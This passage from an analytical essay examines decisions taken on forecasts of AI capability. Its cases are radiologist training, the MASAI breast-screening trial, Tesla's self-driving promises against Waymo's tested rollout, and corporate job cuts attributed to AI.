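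Hinton had some reason to rely on a forecast, even though his advice was poor. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so a programme that admitted someone in 2016 was preparing them for the job market of 2021 or later. Nobody could test the AI of 2021 in 2016, so any decision about training had to rest on a forecast. But training too few radiologists would do much more harm than training too many. Surplus radiologists can move into other medical work, whereas a shortage leaves patients waiting and takes at least five years to repair. If careers last 35 years, closing the programmes for five years would have removed about a seventh of the profession.

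#### The MASAI trial

A hospital that wants to use AI today can test it. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, an AI system scored each woman's risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read her scan. The system also marked suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening, then excluded 19 from the analysis. The paper compares the two groups' rates of *interval cancer*, meaning breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This measure is demanding because a system can't improve its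 score by flagging harmless growths.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, as HealthDay (2026) reports. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The uncertainty in the ratio is approximately:

> (82 / 93) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) ≈ 0.65 to 1.18

The AI-supported method could lead to anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that it was not worse by more than a margin they chose in advance, but they did not show that it misses fewer cancers. In earlier results from the same trial, radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers at screening and did 44% less reading. Together, the results make a strong case for this particular use.

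That use was narrow, since at least one radiologist still read every scan. The trial also took nearly five years from the first enrolment in April 2021 to the final result, about as long as Hinton had predicted AI would need to overtake the whole profession. By then the tested system was several years old, and a hospital buying a newer version would need further evidence about it.

### Driving

#### Tesla's dates

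Tesla has sold Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2016 on the promise that software updates would eventually let the car drive without supervision. A Reuters report in The Standard (2026) and *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) record how later promises turned out. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the newest promise, made at a shareholders' meeting on 3 December.

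| Date of promise | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in only a handful of cities by July 2026 |
| January 2026 | Robotaxis in seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June | Two by then, and three more in July |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the second quarter of 2027, inside robotaxi zones | Not yet due |
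| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving works "everywhere on Earth" in 2027 | Not yet due |

The last promise is Elon Musk's personal forecast, not company guidance. It may be compatible with the October promise, because software can work in places where no regulator has approved it. But the October promise is much smaller than the first buyers expected. Under it, owners would add their cars to a fleet that Tesla manages, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where that fleet already operates.

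People have therefore paid for a capability up to ten years before receiving it, and some may never receive it. Many older Teslas have a less powerful computer, known as HW3. According to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026), the company did not answer a prominent question about upgrades for these cars in October.

Regulators have objected mainly to how Tesla described the feature. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announces a ruling that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. From May 2021 Tesla had advertised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department found that the cars could not drive themselves then and still could not in December 2025. Tesla changed its marketing and avoided a suspension of its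 dealer licence, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. In October 2026 it dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe after German objections, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

Tesla now says much the same as the regulators. A footnote in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that the supervised version "does not make the vehicle autonomous". That version had 1.74 million active subscriptions by the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

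Even a supervised system can be dangerous if it fails without warning. In March 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, upgraded an investigation into how Tesla's FSD copes with glare, dust and similar conditions. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect that its cameras' visibility was reduced, or alerted the driver only just before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine.

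We can't judge how safe FSD is overall from nine crashes among about 2.4 million cars, and the regulator, NHTSA, has not yet concluded that there is a defect. The true number of crashes may be higher. NHTSA thinks limits in Tesla's data could have led the company to under-report them, and Senator Markey's office notes that a car whose communications fail in a severe crash sends Tesla no data.

#### The robotaxi service

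Tesla has been far more careful with cars that have nobody in the driver's seat, and its deployment of them looks quite conventional despite the company's extravagant forecasts. It began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors. It keeps the service areas small, largely avoids highways and has expanded one city at a time. Musk said in July that Tesla wanted to grow as fast as possible "without harm to anyone".

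Tesla's driverless mileage grew from 380,000 miles in July to nearly two million by the end of September. That is too little to tell whether the cars are safe. At the human crash rates Waymo uses, drivers would have about 0.4 crashes causing serious injury or worse over two million miles, so a fleet no safer than those drivers would have none about two-thirds of the time. By the rule of three, Tesla needs around 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it at least matches human drivers. It could get there within months if the summer's growth continues.

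Tesla reported 14 crashes in roughly the first eight months of its Austin robotaxi service, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Their causes vary. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote human operator was driving in at least two of them. One operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence.

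#### Waymo's expansion

Waymo (2023) published an account of its first million miles without a human driver, which included two collisions serious enough for a police report. Although Waymo expanded in stages, its total reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026, doubling about every five months for three and a half years.

Waymo now reports that its robotaxis have had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. They have also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. There were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, perhaps because a robotaxi can do less about the driver behind it.

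Waymo produced these figures itself. It counts its own crashes using federally required reports, and its researchers built the human benchmark from police records, adjusted for where the cars drive. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo concedes that no perfect comparison exists. Quartz notes that the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the benchmark would have to be very wrong to account for a gap of 58 to three.

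Waymo's forecasts were also too optimistic. In 2018 it announced that up to 20,000 electric Jaguars would be built for its service over two years of production, which could provide a million trips a day, but it fell far short of that by the deadline. The mistake affected the company's plans more than its passengers, because Waymo didn't remove the human driver from a new service on the basis of the planned date alone. Some faults still occurred despite this caution, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

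Comparing the companies doesn't isolate the effect of testing. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras, and Waymo could draw on Google's money for years without selling a car. Tesla might have needed just as long to reach driverless operation if Musk had never named a date. But the forecast clearly changed how Tesla sold the feature, since customers paid for it before anyone could test it.

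### Staffing

The survey of over 1,000 executives that Davenport and Srinivasan described in January 2026 found that companies were cutting jobs because of what AI might do later. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, by Hoque, Davenport and Scade, gives figures from what appears to be the same survey. Some 60% of the executives had cut staff or hiring and linked this to AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second leaves out small cuts. Even so, companies evidently made many of the cuts in anticipation of what AI would do.

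Executives have also overestimated their own job cuts. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). Now 39% expect a reduction in the following year. If the ratio of reported to expected reductions stays the same, about 17% will report one. The forecasts could be more accurate this time because the models are much better.

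#### Results of the cuts

*AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a Gartner study in which 80% of the companies surveyed had reduced their workforce, but the cuts did not correlate with a higher return on investment. This share is far higher than McKinsey's 14%, probably because the two firms surveyed different kinds of company and asked different questions. The lack of correlation is evidence against the claim that AI becomes profitable through job cuts, but it doesn't show that the cuts do harm.

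Researchers in an August 2026 study analysed millions of job satisfaction reviews together with company accounts and announcements of AI investments and layoffs. One of them argues in Fortune (2026) that layoffs made in the name of AI offset any expected productivity gain because they turn the remaining employees against the technology. This is plausible, since employees who fear for their jobs have little reason to help a new system succeed. But companies already in trouble are more likely both to lay people off and to perform badly afterwards, so it is hard to tell whether the layoffs caused the poor performance.

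HRTechEdge's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that 32% of organisations that cut jobs to save money through AI later rehired after finding that AI couldn't do all of the work. The figure comes from Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software and so benefits if employers worry about planning badly. The other 68% did not report rehiring, though some of them may have accepted worse service.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia made one of the clearest reversals. In July 2025 it announced plans to cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff stay. Even on the bank's own figure, the bot had saved only about nine calls per working day for each job it planned to cut. Counting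 calls for a few more weeks before the announcement might well have shown whether they were falling.

The payments company Klarna had more mixed results. In 2024 it said that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that focusing on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. But it kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents. It seems that AI could handle most of the chats, as Klarna had expected, but that the company underestimated how many people it would still need for the rest.

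Elsewhere, the replacement of staff with AI seems to have lasted, though outsiders know little about how well the AI does the work. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* describes AI agents displacing finance staff at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and says that IBM laid off 8,000 people, mostly in human resources, and replaced them with agents. The IBM figure is doubtful, because IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that AI had replaced a couple of hundred human resources workers and that the company's total employment had gone up.

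#### Cuts that only look like bets on AI

A company may name AI as the reason for cuts it would have made anyway, since investors would generally rather hear about automation than about weak sales or earlier overhiring. TechTarget (2026) cites a count of more than 127,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2026, more than 97,000 of them attributed to AI. But that category includes cuts made to pay for AI investment or in response to market disruption, so a layoff attributed to AI does not necessarily mean that an AI system can do the work.

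Wider figures support this doubt. In January 2026, 83% of the companies in a global index of 1,200 had fewer employees than a year earlier. S&P Global (2026) points out that this decline is much broader than AI alone could explain. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI was reducing total employment in the near term. Larger firms expected job cuts, smaller ones expected modest gains, and routine clerical work was declining.

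The plans that chief executives report also vary between surveys. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) covers a KPMG survey in which only 9% of the heads of large US companies planned AI-related job cuts in 2026. In KPMG's global survey the previous summer, 35% planned such cuts within two to five years. The longer period probably explains much of the difference. Companies can also have reasons to hide the role of AI, such as avoiding a fight with a union, so they may understate its role as well as overstate it.

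### Wrong forecasts, wrong dates and missing tests

In most of these cases, the forecast was roughly right about what AI would be able to do, but wrong about when it would be able to or how much of the job that ability covered.

| Decision | The forecast | Whether a test was possible first |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training radiologists | Overestimated how soon AI would improve and how much of the job is reading images | No, because the AI in question did not exist |
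| Sell self-driving in advance | Too early by years; Waymo has shown that driverless cars are possible | Yes, by waiting to sell it until it worked |
| Cut call-centre jobs (Commonwealth Bank) | Overestimated the fall in calls | Yes, probably within weeks |
| Cut customer service staff (Klarna) | Mostly right about chats, wrong about quality | Yes, by comparing the quality of service |

A missing test therefore explains the bank's mistake much better than Hinton's. For a decision with a long lead time, the remedy is to choose an option that works reasonably well under several forecasts. A hospital system unsure about AI in 2016 could have kept training radiologists and taught them more of the work beyond reading images.

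These examples can show that acting on a forecast sometimes goes wrong, and how, but not how often. All of them are famous, and failures and reversals attract more attention than quiet successes. Some early decisions have paid off, including Anthropic's bet that programming agents would improve. To estimate how often early action fails, researchers would have to compare firms that cut staff before a trial with similar firms that cut staff after one, measuring their costs and quality of service several years later. Even then they would struggle to find some of the successes, because a company has little reason to admit that it dismissed people on a guess if the decision worked out.
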